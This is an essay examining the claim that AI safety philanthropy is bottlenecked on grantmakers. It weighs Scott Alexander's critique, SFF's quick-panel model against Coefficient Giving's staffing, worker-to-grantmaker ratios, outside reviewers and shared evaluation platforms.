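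Scott Alexander used the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as a counterexample to Muehlhauser's appeal in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Alexander among that year's recommenders. He argued that if SFF can choose good grants with people hired for a month or two, the work is easy and Coefficient Giving should be able to do it that way too. If the work is too hard for that, he argued, SFF does harm and should stop. He could not see how SFF could be doing good while Coefficient Giving begged for staff and strong organizations still needed money.

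The five organizations he thought could absorb an extra $10 million were Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. Another commenter, Julia Wise, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of them, most within the previous year, though perhaps not at the level he had in mind.

The table sets a possible remedy beside each of the four reasons Muehlhauser gave for such gaps.

| Why a good organization may lack money | Cause of the gap | What could close it |
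|---|---|---|
| It wants funders other than Coefficient Giving | Money, which is scarcer elsewhere | More donors |
| Further spending would do good, but too little per dollar | The funding bar | A lower bar |
| It found new uses for money soon after its last grant | Staff time | More staff, or larger grants in the first place |
| It is waiting for a renewal or an expansion | Staff time | More staff, or quicker renewals |

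He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large new grant. But he did not say which reason applied to which organization, so his answer shows that such gaps can exist but not how many result from a lack of staff. Larks, a commenter, suggested that he tell SFF privately which reason applied to each applicant. That would take little time and would help SFF avoid groups that Coefficient Giving had rejected on their merits.

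SFF's figures suggest that the first two reasons matter. In 2025 its recommenders gave Palisade, METR, MATS and Tarbell a total of about $2.8 million. With another $15 million, they would have given the four only $2.3 million more and spread the rest among dozens of other applicants. The four may still have had useful things to do with $10 million. Mowshowitz admired METR's work in 2024 but limited his support because METR could raise money elsewhere and its needs were outgrowing the fund. He preferred to save his budget for groups that other donors would find harder to support.

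Zach described a similar division of labour, in which Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to support good projects it won't fund and leave the organizations it fully funds to Coefficient Giving. If so, each funder may expect the other to pay for a well-known group, and a larger staff at Coefficient Giving would help only if the group's renewal was waiting for review there.

Alexander also leaves out a third possibility, that quick grantmaking works for some grants and not for others. A panel can recognize METR's good work from its years of public results, but it cannot fund an organization that does not exist yet. Muehlhauser replied that, as far as he knew, practically all of SFF's grants went to applicants, whereas he wanted new staff mainly for active grantmaking.

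That reply explains why his team wanted more people. It answers Alexander's question about idle money less well, because Coefficient Giving could use quick methods for established groups and save its scarce grantmakers for new ones. It moved toward this in 2026 by reducing its vetting of clearly strong grants.

In a comment under the same post, Aaron Scher distinguished between a funder with many strong applicants and little money, and one with plenty of money and few strong applicants. This may help explain why the two funders differ. SFF resembles the first kind, which mainly has to rank applications. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that the 2025 round had more high-quality applications than before, and that many applicants were growing beyond what the fund could support. Scher saw Coefficient Giving as closer to the second kind, where ranking helps less.

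### Twenty-eight workers for each grantmaker

Marcus Abramovitch's ratio of 28 AI safety workers to each grantmaker is based on two rough estimates. He estimated that there were 1,400 workers by taking one forum member's figures for 2022 and 2025 and assuming exponential growth. He chose 50 grantmakers from within Hazell's range of 30 to 60. The ratio would be 47 with 30 grantmakers and 23 with 60. Abramovitch also assumed that organizations average about ten people, so each grantmaker would be responsible for fewer than three organizations, which seemed to him very few.

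The three-organization figure doesn't match what grantmakers do. Coefficient Giving's technical investigators averaged about 70 grants each in 2025. Another commenter, Jo, partly explained the difference by pointing out that many grants support one independent researcher for a short period, and these take far more grantmaking time per worker than a grant to an organization. The ratio also leaves out the time funders spend reading applications they reject.

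The Coefficient Giving grantmaker who replied to him as cb, presumably associate programme officer Catherine Brewer, thought 1,400 was too low because it missed some staff at AI companies and some academics. She also proposed a different ratio, between the number of grantmakers and the number of people who could work on AI safety if funded.

Brewer later gave 80,000 Hours the example of two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and started a new organization with seed money from Coefficient Giving. Both had other offers, and she thought the grant probably wouldn't have happened if the decision had been slower. Before the grant, Abramovitch would have counted them in his total as people who already worked at a company and didn't need a funder.

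Abramovitch answered that the existing ratio of grantmakers to workers must carry some information, because if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do the work themselves. He thought Brewer's alternative was less relevant, since many people would count nearly all of humanity as possible recruits. A number that large would show a shortage however many grantmakers there were.

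Both ratios leave out how much grantmaker time it takes to start an organization. Suppose funders wanted to double the field to 2,800 people in two years, entirely through new ten-person organizations. That would take 140 organizations, or 1.4 a year for each of 50 grantmakers. If starting one takes a tenth of a grantmaker's year, the existing staff could do it easily. If it takes half a year, the work would fill 70% of their time and leave little for renewals. No funder has published how much time it takes, although Coefficient Giving could probably estimate it from its records.

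### Outside experience and outside reviewers

David T, another commenter, thought 28 workers per grantmaker was low compared with other fields. Space technology programmes require specialist reviews of 75-page applications, and some government subsidy schemes fund fewer than 5% of applicants. He asked whether AI safety funders used part-time external reviewers, which he called the standard way to remove such bottlenecks, but conceded that truly independent AI specialists might be hard to find.

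SFF already has conflicts of interest among its recommenders. Its six main-track recommenders in 2025 included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the fund recommended $1.6 million for that institute in the same round. All but $46,000 came through the Freedom track, where neither was a recommender. Coefficient Giving could similarly separate outside experts from grants to their own organizations, or ask outsiders to judge only the technical part of a proposal while its own staff decide.

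Critics also object that the field draws its grantmakers from too small a circle. In mid-2025 the head of an AI policy group checked the careers of staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. His group had sought money from several of these funders without success. He found a few people who had worked at mainstream charities, but nobody on an AI safety team who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. He wanted the funders to hire people with that experience, publish their criteria and score each application in writing. In his earlier work on homelessness services, independent judges had scored applications against a detailed list, and charities knew in advance what would earn points.

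He had an obvious grievance, and his survey relied on public biographies. But the finding matters for the capacity claim because these funders had hardly recruited experienced programme officers from other foundations. Such officers would not need to know much about AI to handle an ordinary renewal, or to make the kind of checks a generalist already made for Mendel.

Scoring by points would transfer less well, because an inspector can count beds in a shelter, while a funder may wait years to learn whether an alignment method was useful. One LTFF manager doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, though some philanthropic funds do. A better objection to scoring is that grantees might chase whatever a funder counts, such as meetings with congressional staff. The critic accepted that risk and wanted grantmakers to be able to overrule the scores if they explained why. Even a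 loose written standard would make it easier to hand applications to outside reviewers, because the reviewers would know what to judge.

Funders could also share evaluations. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public platform where donors with $100,000 to more than $10 million to give could see which projects several people they trust consider excellent and underfunded. This would spare small donors from repeating one another's investigations. It would be less useful for sharing confidential information, such as what Muehlhauser had about some of SFF's grantees.

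Another proposal is to have different people identify a gap, design a project and run it, rather than expecting one applicant to do all three. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, accepts project ideas from people who don't intend to carry them out. It pays $10,000 for a proposal it publishes and $1,000 for an idea, then helps to find a leader and a funder. Atlas Computing, a nonprofit, is hiring people to look for neglected problems full-time. Such groups could take over the first step of active grantmaking from Coefficient Giving's staff. Jay K, commenting under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, counted some of the institute's projects among the possible successes of active grantmaking, but thought the evidence was still unclear. Even with a well-written plan, capable founders are no easier to find, and someone has to persuade one to adopt another person's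 idea.
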